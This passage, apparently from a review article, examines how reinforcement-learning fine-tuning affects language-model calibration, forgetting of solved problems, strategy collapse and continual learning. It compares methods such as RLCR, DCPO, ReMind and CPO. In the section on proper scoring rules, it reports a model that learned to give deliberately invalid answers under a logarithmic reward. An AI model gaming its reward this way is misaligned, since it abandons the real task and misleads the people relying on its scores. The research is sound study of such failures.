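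Damani and colleagues also asked the starting model to analyse its confidence while solving the problem, but got the RL model's confidence by adding a sentence after its answer. When they prompted the HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty in writing first, its ECE in other domains fell from 0.46 to 0.39, slightly below the starting model's 0.40. Some of the RL model's higher calibration error may therefore come from how they asked for its confidence.

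Averages can also hide poor calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards seemed well calibrated because it stated 85% to 100% confidence on every question and happened to get about 90% right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward in a method they call RLCR:

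reward = z − (q − z)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49, and one that states 95% gets 0.43. A model that states its true chance p of being right gets p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always gets a higher average reward.

Under some proper scoring rules, a model can earn more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to answer correctly. When a logarithmic penalty is added to the reward for correctness, a model that has a 25% chance of being right and says so earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained this way learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time and scored 0%, while a model trained with the Brier penalty scored 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version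 still scored 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Training on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correctness, reduced accuracy to zero.

RLCR's cost in accuracy varies between studies. The table compares it with right-or-wrong rewards in the training domain.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong → RLCR (%) | ECE, right-or-wrong → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
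| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4 → 56.5 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |

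The loss is below 1 point in four cases and above 7 in one. The average for Ma and colleagues also obscures a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, although that test has only 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict. In an overconfident model whose right answers tend to be its more confident ones, making right answers more probable also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for a right answer and separately rewards the confidence tokens for stating a number close to a target. The target is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If five of eight answers are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks,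 with an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers merged the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

RL-ARC extends RLCR's reward with a separate confidence score for the reasoning. Lee and Lee report that it recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost on the distilled Llama (56.7%).

These methods are all limited because RL can reinforce only the confidence values that a model actually states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before RL. Applying RLCR to Qwen3-8B lowered ECE but did not raise AUC. Between an easier and a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%.

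As a remedy, they add a stage of SFT before RL. They sample 50 answers to each question from the model itself and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and that answer's correctness. The model then learns confidence values from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones. This improved calibration and ranking under five RL methods, with comparable accuracy.

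SFT before RL was less successful in an experiment by Damani and colleagues, who used 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. After RLCR on mathematics, accuracy in other domains was 43.8% with the SFT stage and 50.9% without it. The model often found the right answer but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting habit.

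### Calibration after supervised fine-tuning

None of these experiments compares RL with SFT on the same task at similar gain. The nearest evidence comes from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared three released models at each of two sizes: a Qwen2.5 assistant, a model DeepSeek trained with SFT on R1's reasoning, and a version of DeepSeek's model that another developer trained further with RL. The table gives ECE for stated confidence on two reasoning tests and two tests of factual knowledge.

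| Size | Training | AIME | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Assistant | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.436 |
| 14B | SFT on reasoning | 0.342 | 0.244 | 0.719 | 0.523 |
| 14B | SFT, then RL | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.705 | 0.514 |
| 32B | Assistant | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| 32B | SFT on reasoning | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| 32B | SFT, then RL | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |

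RL lowered ECE in every column, including on subjects the model had not been trained on. On factual questions, SFT worsened calibration, and RL reversed a little of that effect at 14 billion parameters and nearly all of it at 32 billion. These results contradict the idea that right-or-wrong rewards always make calibration worse.

Part of the improvement in ECE on reasoning tests comes from higher accuracy. On AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 46.7% after SFT and 57.7% after RL. Adding the ECE to each accuracy suggests that average confidence was about 87%, 81% and 80%, so the model was overconfident at every stage. But it also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUC rising from 0.670 to 0.847 after SFT and 0.873 after RL. This AUC compares answers to different questions, which is easier than ranking several answers to the same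 question, as the CAPO experiments do.

The factual results have their own bias because Zeng and colleagues counted only the questions each model attempted. The 14-billion-parameter assistant declined 1,136 questions, while the SFT model declined 102 and the RL model 103. The assistant may therefore look better calibrated partly because it skipped questions that the other two got wrong.

These RL models had already been through SFT, so the comparison can't show what RL alone would have done. Yao and colleagues, who tested models trained with RL alone, found worse calibration after either SFT or RL by itself.

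### Whether worse calibration is forgetting

Before RL, the models were already overconfident, and their stated confidence poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so they had little calibration skill to forget. Qwen2.5-7B's AUC on HotpotQA was 0.54 before RL, barely better than chance, and 0.50 afterward. ECE rose measurably outside the training domain, but this made already poor calibration only somewhat worse.

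Token-based confidence is a better candidate for forgetting. Pretraining teaches a model to assign accurate probabilities to text, and Wang, Lou and colleagues regard pretrained models as well calibrated in this sense. Qwen3-8B had a token-based AUC of 0.796 before GRPO, so it had an ability to lose. However, both studies that measured this loss trained and tested on mathematics, so they show a side effect within the target task but do not test whether token-based confidence also deteriorates on other subjects.

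Some of the lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones may still be recoverable. After RL on HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, but the probabilities it gave to its answer tokens had an AUC of 0.72. The model's outputs therefore still carried information about which answers were right. After RL on mathematics, the answer probabilities did little better than chance, at 0.52, but a separate classifier of the same size, trained to judge the model's solutions, reached 0.78.

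## Problems a model could solve and then lost during one training run

RL can worsen calibration while accuracy on the target task rises. Because accuracy is an average, it can also stay steady while a model learns to solve some problems and loses the ability to solve others. The drop in performance on other tasks doesn't include these losses, but they still matter when comparing RL with SFT, because a model that keeps its other abilities may be losing parts of the task it is learning.

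### Counting gains and losses separately

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, compare two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Their learning rate is the share of all test problems that the later copy solves and the earlier one did not. (This is unrelated to the learning rate that sets the size of each update.) Their forgetting rate is the share that the earlier copy solved and the later one does not. It follows that

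change in accuracy = learning rate − forgetting rate

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, then gains 12 and loses 9. The learning rate is 12% of all 100 problems, the forgetting rate is 9%, and accuracy rises 3 points to 63%. But the 9 lost problems are 15% of the 60 the model used to solve.

Chance alone can produce losses of this size if the model gets only one attempt at each problem. A model that always solves 42 of the 100 problems, solves another 36 half the time, and never solves the remaining 22 will score about 60 on each test. If tested twice, it will "lose" about 9 problems and "gain" about 9, even though it hasn't changed. Researchers can tell real losses from chance only by sampling many answers to each problem.

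Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled 32 answers to each problem. They found forgetting rates often above 10%, and as high as 35% between distant checkpoints. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME stalled or fell after about 140. If the forgetting rates come from the same test, which has 30 problems, 35% is only about 10 problems. Their definition doesn't specify how many of the 32 answers must be right for a problem to count as solved.

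The clearest evidence of loss comes from comparing the average share of correct answers with the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. The table lists both for the starting model, the RL model and RLoop, the researchers' remedy.

| Test | Correct answers (%): start, RL, RLoop | Solved at least once in 32 (%): start, RL, RLoop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 6.0, 31.0, 37.6 | 46.7, 63.3, 73.3 |
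| MinervaMath | 8.5, 18.4, 19.9 | 31.6, 29.6, 32.6 |
| Omni-Math | 8.0, 19.8, 21.0 | 36.2, 30.0, 37.0 |
| MATH | 24.7, 56.8, 58.9 | 76.0, 70.2, 80.0 |

On MATH, RL more than doubled the share of correct answers, but the share of problems solved at least once fell by 5.8 points. After RL, the model could solve fewer problems, though it was much more reliable on those it could solve. The same happened on MinervaMath and Omni-Math, but not on AIME.

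RLoop collects correct answers from several checkpoints of an RL run, keeps the answers to hard problems, and trains the starting model on them with SFT. Another round of RL then starts from the resulting model.

### Why a mastered problem can slip

A problem that the model always gets right has no influence on GRPO training, but updates from other problems keep changing the weights the model uses to solve it. If the model starts getting the problem wrong some of the time, GRPO can reinforce the right answers only if the problem comes up again, which doesn't happen in a run that goes through the data once.

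Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. They trained it with GRPO and no KL penalty on problems that a smaller model had failed all four times it tried. They call a problem mastered if all the sampled answers, usually eight, are right. Their regression rate is the share of mastered problems that are no longer mastered at a later checkpoint, which corresponds to the 15% in the example above.

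During GRPO, accuracy on validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. By the end, the model had solved about 500 problems at some point and was getting about 190 of those wrong. This measure exaggerates forgetting, because a problem that the model solves one time in five throughout training counts as solved after its first success and then appears lost in four out of five later tests.

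Qin and colleagues also rechecked mastered training problems, and 269 of 1,275 checks (21%) produced both right and wrong answers. The run used their remedy, so these checks don't measure plain GRPO. Chance could also explain a figure this high, since a model with a constant 97% success rate on a problem would get at least one of eight answers wrong in 22% of checks. The first test can overstate mastery, because a model that solves a problem only 90% of the time passes it 43% of the time.

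### What repeated sampling shows

To reduce the noise, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training. The table groups the problems by how often the starting model solved them. "Review" is the researchers' remedy, described below. The last two columns count any fall in a problem's success rate, however small.

| Starting success rate | Problems | Average success (%): start, GRPO, GRPO with review | Fell under GRPO (%) | Fell with review (%) |
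|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0.0, 10.1, 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7, 44.3, 47.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7, 63.0, 68.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3, 69.9, 76.3 | 21.8 | 14.5 |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1, 83.5, 90.2 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6, 85.9, 88.3 | 21.1 | 18.4 |
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1, 97.8, 98.1 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| All | 700 | 26.9, 48.6, 51.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

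The model kept nearly everything it could reliably do before training. On the 87 problems it had solved more than 90% of the time, average success fell by 0.3 points, so the 12.6% counted as falling mostly changed very little. The serious losses were among problems the starting model solved only sometimes. Of the 292 it solved at least once but no more than half the time, GRPO left 32 unsolved. Some of these losses may be noise, since a model that solves a problem one time in 64 will fail all 64 new attempts more than a third of the time.

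These figures compare the start of training with the end, so they don't count problems the model learned and then lost in between. Such problems are most of what the researchers mean by turnover.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that a model can lose problems it has mastered. Qin and colleagues trained copies of one checkpoint on a set of mastered problems, either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed model fell behind on a test that required 16 right answers out of 16. Chance affects both models, so it can't easily explain a gap that grows with the delay. However, the gap includes what the immediately trained model learned from its extra practice as well as what the delayed model lost.

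### What revisiting mastered problems achieves

The remedy, called ReMind, puts a random quarter of newly mastered problems into a queue. Every fifth training step, a tenth of the batch comes from this queue. Problems that the model still solves every time leave the queue, and the others go to the back. These reviews make up about 2% of training.

Average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks was 57.9% before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after ReMind. Three further ReMind runs averaged 64.2%, but the researchers report only one GRPO run. Most of ReMind's gain over GRPO doesn't depend on tracking which problems the model has mastered. Reviewing problems chosen at random from all those seen so far gave 62.9%, and choosing at random from mastered problems gave 62.4%. On the validation problems, GRPO reached 49.7% after a second full pass, while ReMind reached 53.9% after one.

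ReMind also reduced the number of once-solved problems that the model now got wrong, from about 190 to 155. This is not separate evidence of better retention, because both models had solved about 500 problems at some point, and the one that currently solved more had to have lost fewer.

The researchers later tested both models on problems that had left the queue by step 200. The ReMind model failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5% of the problems, and the GRPO model did so on 15.3%. A model that solved each problem 99% of the time would fail at least one attempt on about 15% of them, so even the GRPO model may still have been able to solve nearly all of them. The comparison also favours ReMind, because the ReMind model had already passed these problems in review.

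### Interference between single problems

If updates from other problems make a model worse at those it has mastered, the effect should be largest when the model trains on one problem at a time. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three problems in turn, for up to 700 steps each, and sampled 16 answers per problem to track progress.

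On its first problem, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 6 right answers out of 16 to all 16. After 50 steps on the second problem, its score on the first fell to 10, and it later recovered partly. Cui and colleagues then retrained this model on the first problem. The table also tracks four versions of a geometry problem that the model had mastered, two of which were the second and third training problems.

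| Steps of retraining | First problem (right out of 16) | Four mastered problems (right out of 64) | Accuracy on 192 other problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 64 | 78.1 |
| 25 | 10 | 22 | 74.0 |
| 50 | 11 | 19 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 12 | 17 | 73.4 |
| 150 | 14 | 23 | 74.0 |
| 200 | 16 | 23 | 75.0 |

A fall from 64 to 23 is far too large to be chance. The model had lost most of the four problems after 25 steps, before it had improved on the first problem at all, so it wasn't simply exchanging one skill for another. The damage also spread a little beyond these problems, with accuracy on the full MATH-500 benchmark falling from 86.8% to 84.8%.

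The 2-billion-parameter model kept a perfect score on its first problem through all later training. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse at its second problem while training on it, falling from 10 right answers out of 16 to none within 200 steps, which left GRPO with no right answers to reinforce.

Smaller changes in these counts mean little. Cui and colleagues appear to have tested the same 4-billion-parameter checkpoint twice on one problem, and it scored 5 out of 16 the first time and 10 the second. The design also exaggerates the danger of forgetting in ordinary RL, where each update usually averages over a hundred or more problems. The design resembles training on one task after another, on a much smaller scale.

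### Elementary skills that erode

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, looked for losses in elementary skills. They invented four symbolic systems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. One imitates a cipher machine with three rotors, each showing a letter. Combining two settings means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting from A = 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with GRPO for 100 training steps on 12,800 single-step problems, and tested them on problems with two to five steps.

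RL helped with these longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps only 0.24% of the time, but at 70% per step it succeeds 17% of the time. Of the problems the models had never solved in 128 attempts, they came to solve 22.6% at least one time in eight.

The researchers also tested each step separately. Accuracy improved on most steps, but the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at many steps they had already done well. The Qwen models showed few such losses. Wang, Li and colleagues show these results in a scatter plot but give no overall rate of loss. If they sampled each step 128 times, as they did whole problems, chance alone could move the measured accuracy of a step at 90% by only about 3 or 4 points.

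The researchers argue that RL maximises the average reward, so it can improve one skill while making another worse. Suppose 90 problems use a skill that rises from 30% to 70%, and 10 use a skill that falls from 90% to 50%. The average reward still rises, from 0.36 to 0.68. This shows that such a loss is possible under RL, but doesn't explain why it happens, since improving both skills would raise the average further. The training data were also split evenly among the four systems, so none was a neglected minority. The losses would have to come from some finer division that the researchers don't identify. They attribute Qwen's stability to more logically consistent answers, but did not test this separately.

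The same argument applies to SFT, which minimises an average loss over its examples, so the argument gives no reason to expect RL to erode skills faster than SFT does.

### Collapse onto one way of solving problems

A model can also lose alternative ways of solving the same problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, link this to sudden falls in accuracy late in training. They saw such collapses in Qwen and Phi models under GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL penalty or a similar one. (Unstable settings, such as training on stale samples, can also cause collapse.)

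They define a strategy by how answers respond to training. An update that reinforces answer j also changes the probability of answer i:

change in log p(i) ≈ update size × advantage of j × Kᵢⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = ∇log p(i) · ∇log p(j)

Here ∇log p(i) is the direction to move the weights to make answer i more probable. If Kᵢⱼ is positive, reinforcing one answer also reinforces the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if Kᵢⱼ is positive and reinforcing any other answer affects both similarly. Strategies defined this way match what a person would call a method fairly well. When another model sorted correct answers to MATH problems by solution method, pairs that used the same method had much higher values of K than pairs that used different ones.

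GRPO makes strategies compete because it scores each answer relative to its group's average reward. Suppose a model tries algebra on a problem half the time, with 80% success, and geometry the other half, with 60% success. The average reward is 0.7, so algebra answers score 0.1 above it on average and geometry answers 0.1 below. Training makes geometry less common, although it usually works. More of the next samples then use algebra, and the shift continues.

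A right-or-wrong reward does not require this shift, but Huang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about update size and answer length, GRPO is very likely to concentrate almost all probability on one strategy. They also show that a KL penalty may not prevent this. With a penalty of weight β, the best balance gives each strategy a share proportional to

(share in the reference model) × e^(reward / β)

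If two strategies start out equally common and one gets 0.1 more reward, the better one ends up with 73% of the probability when β is 0.1 and 99% when β is 0.02. A larger β would keep the probabilities closer to equal but give up some reward.

The link between concentration and collapse is less certain. A model that always uses algebra can still be right if algebra works. Huang and colleagues argue that high accuracy across a whole test requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and that accuracy collapses when training pushes the number below it. But their formula gives this minimum only up to an unknown constant, so it can't predict when a model will fail. They report that every model they checked, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, was above their estimate of the minimum. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test whether falling below the minimum causes collapse. Accuracy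 did not collapse on GPQA, where the formula does not apply because each question has only four possible answers, and this gives the theory some indirect support.

The researchers' remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four strategies to the model for each problem and adds a penalty when one strategy's answers gain probability faster than the others'. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO. GRPO still scored 43.3% when the model was given suggested strategies without the penalty, so the penalty seems to matter. The researchers' graphs also show that accuracy stayed stable under Mesh Learning but eventually collapsed under the other training methods. However, the penalty compares the model with its pre-RL version, so it may stabilise training in ways unrelated to strategies.

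### Whether supervised fine-tuning loses fewer problems

These studies mostly compare one kind of RL with another, or a model before and after RL, so they can't show whether a model trained with SFT would lose fewer of the problems it could once solve. Qin and colleagues include an SFT model in one comparison. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 37.6% before training to 44.1% after, but the average doesn't show which problems the model gained or lost.

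The method of tracking individual examples came from supervised learning. Qin and colleagues credit a 2019 study by Toneva and colleagues, which counted how often a neural network classified an example correctly and later got it wrong. That study scored each example only once per check, so its counts can't distinguish partial from complete forgetting.

SFT may protect mastered problems better than GRPO, as long as they are in its training data. Unlike GRPO, it keeps raising the probability of a correct answer every time the answer appears, even after the model has mastered the problem. Zeng, Liu and colleagues use this difference to justify the SFT stage in RLoop, and the SFT-trained model solved more problems at least once than the RL model on all four tests. But RLoop trained on answers that RL had found and repeated the whole cycle, so we can't credit its advantage to SFT alone. SFT on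 a teacher's answers could also make the model worse at mastered problems by changing how it writes solutions.

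## Training on one task after another

Cui and colleagues trained a model on three problems in turn. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they add abilities to a model over months, because repeating RL on all the old tasks along with each new one is expensive. This is a harder test of RL than the founding studies ran, because the model has to retain each task while it trains on all the later ones. The founding studies taught each task to a fresh copy of a model.

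### A test built from unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests made RL look better than it is. If a dataset is older than the model, similar material may have been in the model's pretraining data, which would make the skill easier to retain. They cite Lai and colleagues (2025), who reported little forgetting after training a Qwen2.5-VL model on datasets published two to seven years before it. Luo and colleagues also object that some tests were too narrow, citing Zhang and colleagues (2026), who drew their conclusions from a single jigsaw task.

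Their own benchmark, MRCL, consists of five image-and-text tasks published between May and October 2025. The models learned them in this order:

1. MedBookVQA: multiple-choice questions about medical images.
2. Navigation: finding the one shortest path across a pictured grid with holes in it.
3. We-Math2.0: mainly geometry problems.
4. Puzzle: putting three shuffled strips of a picture back in order.
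5. FinMME: reading financial charts.

To check how familiar the tasks were, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-VL-4B assigned to the correct answers before training. It was generally lower than for the answers in Lai and colleagues' benchmark. Luo and colleagues report no training runs on the older datasets, so they did not test whether familiarity hides forgetting. They also chose tasks on which the model initially scored low, which left it more to learn and therefore more to forget.

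### How much SFT and RL lost

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT models trained on the questions with bare answers, while the RL models reasoned before answering. Besides GRPO, the researchers tested GSPO, a variant that clips the change in probability of a whole answer instead of each token.

They average accuracy across the five tasks twice, first using each task's score immediately after the model trained on it, then using all five scores at the end of the sequence. The loss is the first average minus the second. The table's last column divides that loss by the gain over the starting score.

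| Size | Method | Before training (%) | Right after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Loss (points) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 27.90 | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.2 | 75% |
| 2B | GRPO | 28.89 | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.6 | 43% |
| 2B | GRPO with KL penalty | 28.89 | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.5 | 33% |
| 2B | GSPO | 28.89 | 64.70 | 49.89 | 14.8 | 41% |
| 4B | SFT | 34.74 | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.5 | 80% |
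| 4B | GRPO | 34.45 | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.9 | 44% |
| 4B | GRPO with KL penalty | 34.45 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.5 | 27% |
| 4B | GSPO | 34.45 | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.1 | 40% |
| 8B | SFT | 36.35 | 62.59 | 42.59 | 20.0 | 76% |
| 8B | GRPO | 35.78 | 66.06 | 56.56 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 8B | GSPO | 35.78 | 69.36 | 55.56 | 13.8 | 41% |

RL forgot a lot at every model size, which refutes the claim that RL inherently resists forgetting. But by the end of the sequence, GRPO had still lost only about half as many points as SFT, and GSPO about two-thirds as many. At 8 billion parameters, GRPO also learned more than SFT, so its smaller loss was not the result of learning less.

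The SFT baseline is weak. Developers who want a reasoning model would normally use SFT on worked solutions, and a model trained to give bare answers may stop reasoning. Luo and colleagues left out worked solutions to avoid giving SFT extra supervision, so their results don't show how much SFT with worked solutions would make a model forget. They also report only one task order and no repeated runs.

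### Where RL forgot more than SFT

RL did worse at one stage, which the final averages do not show. The table tracks Navigation accuracy (%) for the 4-billion-parameter model. CPO, described below, is the researchers' remedy.

| Method | Before any training | After Navigation | After We-Math2.0 | After Puzzle | After FinMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 72.8 | 52.8 | 14.9 | 5.7 |
| GRPO | 20.8 | 46.1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
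| GRPO with KL penalty | 20.8 | 53.9 | 46.5 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| GSPO | 20.8 | 85.9 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 43.2 |
| CPO | 20.8 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 73.7 |

When the GRPO model trained on geometry, its Navigation score fell 35 points, to below its level before the model had trained on any task. The SFT model's score fell 20 points. At all three sizes, GRPO and GSPO lost more than SFT at this stage. If the sequence had stopped there, both would have had a larger average drop than SFT on the two tasks already learned.

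Part of the reason may be that RL learned more geometry. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO's gain on We-Math2.0 was about twice SFT's. But at 2 billion parameters, GRPO gained slightly less than SFT (13 points against 17) and still lost more on Navigation (27 points against 18).

SFT fell behind at the next stage, when the models were trained on jigsaws. The 4-billion-parameter SFT model dropped from 52.8% to 14.9% on Navigation and from 69.1% to 43.0% on the medical questions, while GRPO lost little on either. So which method forgot more depended on the next task, and this sequence happened to include one that was very damaging for SFT.

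Navigation accounts for more than half of the total performance loss for SFT, GRPO and GSPO at 4 billion parameters. It may be unusually fragile because a path scores only if every move is right, so a fall from 98% to 90% accuracy per move would cut success on ten-move paths from 82% to 35%. Luo and colleagues show a GSPO model that solves a three-by-three grid just after Navigation training. After training on the whole sequence of tasks, it skips most of the reasoning on the same grid and walks into a hole.

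The results on outside benchmarks are just as uneven. At 8 billion parameters, the average over eleven tests fell from 59.7 to 55.0 with GRPO and to 51.0 with SFT. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, the score fell from 68.2 to 66.1 with SFT, but to 43.3 with GRPO and 40.0 with GSPO. GRPO's average is higher than SFT's partly because its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, rose by 15 points. Some of the DocVQA loss may be due to answer format, since the RL models had learned to reason at length and the test requires a short phrase.

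### A penalty on the wrong questions

GRPO's KL penalty compares the current model with a reference model on the questions it is training on now. Luo and colleagues argue that these are the wrong questions to compare on, because forgetting is a change in how the model answers earlier ones. A model learning to read charts could stay close to its old behaviour on charts while its behaviour on mazes changes. This may also be why GPT-3's reading scores did not recover when OpenAI increased the penalty on customers' prompts.

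They prove a bound on how much a model can lose on an old task:

loss on old task ≤ B · √( (H/2) · mean KL per token )

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. The KL divergence runs from the old model to the new one, over answers that the old model writes to the old task's questions. The proof has three steps:

1. The average reward can't change by more than B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of answers.
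2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over whole answers.
3. The divergence over whole answers is H times the mean divergence per token, because a model writes one token at a time.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answers have up to 200 tokens, and the mean KL is 0.001 per token. The bound is √(100 × 0.001), or 0.32, so accuracy could fall by at most 32 points. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit in these experiments, the bound is 1.01, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 points with 200-token answers would require a mean KL of 0.000025 per token. The bound is very loose, even for small changes per token, because it treats every change in wording as though it could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

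The bound also applies however the model was trained, so it can't explain why RL would cause more or less forgetting than SFT. It shows only that a model can't forget much if its answers to old questions barely change.

Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's ordinary penalty does not reliably improve retention and makes learning harder, but their results are more favorable to the penalty than this suggests. At 4 billion parameters, it reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and lowered accuracy right after training by less than a point. At 2 billion parameters, it reduced forgetting by about as much, but the model learned 7 points less and finished 2 points lower. A penalty on current questions can therefore partly protect old abilities, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

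### Protecting the weights that moved most

The researchers' remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), works without access to the old tasks' data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most during training: the top 2.5% in each block of weights for the larger models and the top 10% for the smallest. Training on later tasks then adds a penalty to GSPO's objective:

penalty = (100 / number of marked weights) · Σ |current value − value at the end of the previous task|

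Weights that moved far while the model learned a task are probably the ones its answers depend on, though a weight can also move far because of noise in the updates.

CPO cut GSPO's loss from 14.1 to 2.4 points at 4 billion parameters and from 13.8 to 1.8 at 8 billion, with almost no reduction in learning. At 2 billion the loss fell only from 14.8 to 11.5. CPO's final accuracy was 67.3%. Marking the same number of weights at random gave 56.2%, about the same as GSPO alone, so the choice of weights matters. Penalizing the squared change instead of the absolute change gave 57.4%, probably because a squared penalty hardly discourages small movements spread over many weights.

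### Sequences in which RL forgot little

*Beyond Forgetting* trained models on five sequences of tasks. Qwen3-4B learned algorithmic puzzles and algebra from text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned three kinds of visual puzzle. Scores on earlier tasks fell by only 2.5 points on average. The comparable drop for GRPO on MRCL is 13.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers compared the result with joint training, in which one model learns all the tasks at once. Sequential training reached 88% of the joint model's final accuracy on average. To find out how much of the gap came from forgetting, they split the final score for T tasks into parts:

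final average = starting average + learning gain + (T − 1)/T · (forward transfer + backward transfer)

The learning gain is the improvement on a task while the model trains on it. Forward transfer is the change in a task's score before the model trains on it, and backward transfer is the change afterward, which is negative if the model forgets. On the ten algorithmic tasks, sequential training reached 49.9% and joint training 65.3%. If forgetting there was close to the 2.5-point average, it explains only about 2 points of the 15-point gap, and the rest came from learning the new tasks less well.

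The paper attributes the modest forgetting to reasoning skills that the tasks share. On the algorithmic sequence, the researchers measured the direction in which each task would push the model's weights. The directions for 82% of task pairs agreed more than they conflicted, with an average cosine similarity of 0.345, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Accuracy on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs rose before the model trained on it and again while it trained on later tasks.

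A KL penalty for drifting from the model as it was before each task improved retention in these experiments too. The table shows how many percentage points three methods added to or took from the final average, compared with plain sequential training. Prompt replay mixes questions from earlier tasks into training and has the current model write new answers to them.

| Method | From forward transfer | From learning gain | From backward transfer | Total | Final accuracy relative to joint training |
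|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential RL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| With KL penalty | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | 0.95 |
| With prompt replay | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | +6.4 | 1.03 |

The penalty improved retention but reduced learning. Replay retained slightly less than plain sequential training, but it matched joint training because it helped the model learn. This suggests that preventing forgetting may be the smaller part of the problem. The paper's main comparison didn't include SFT, so these results don't show whether RL had an advantage over it on these sequences.

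### Images, model size and task order

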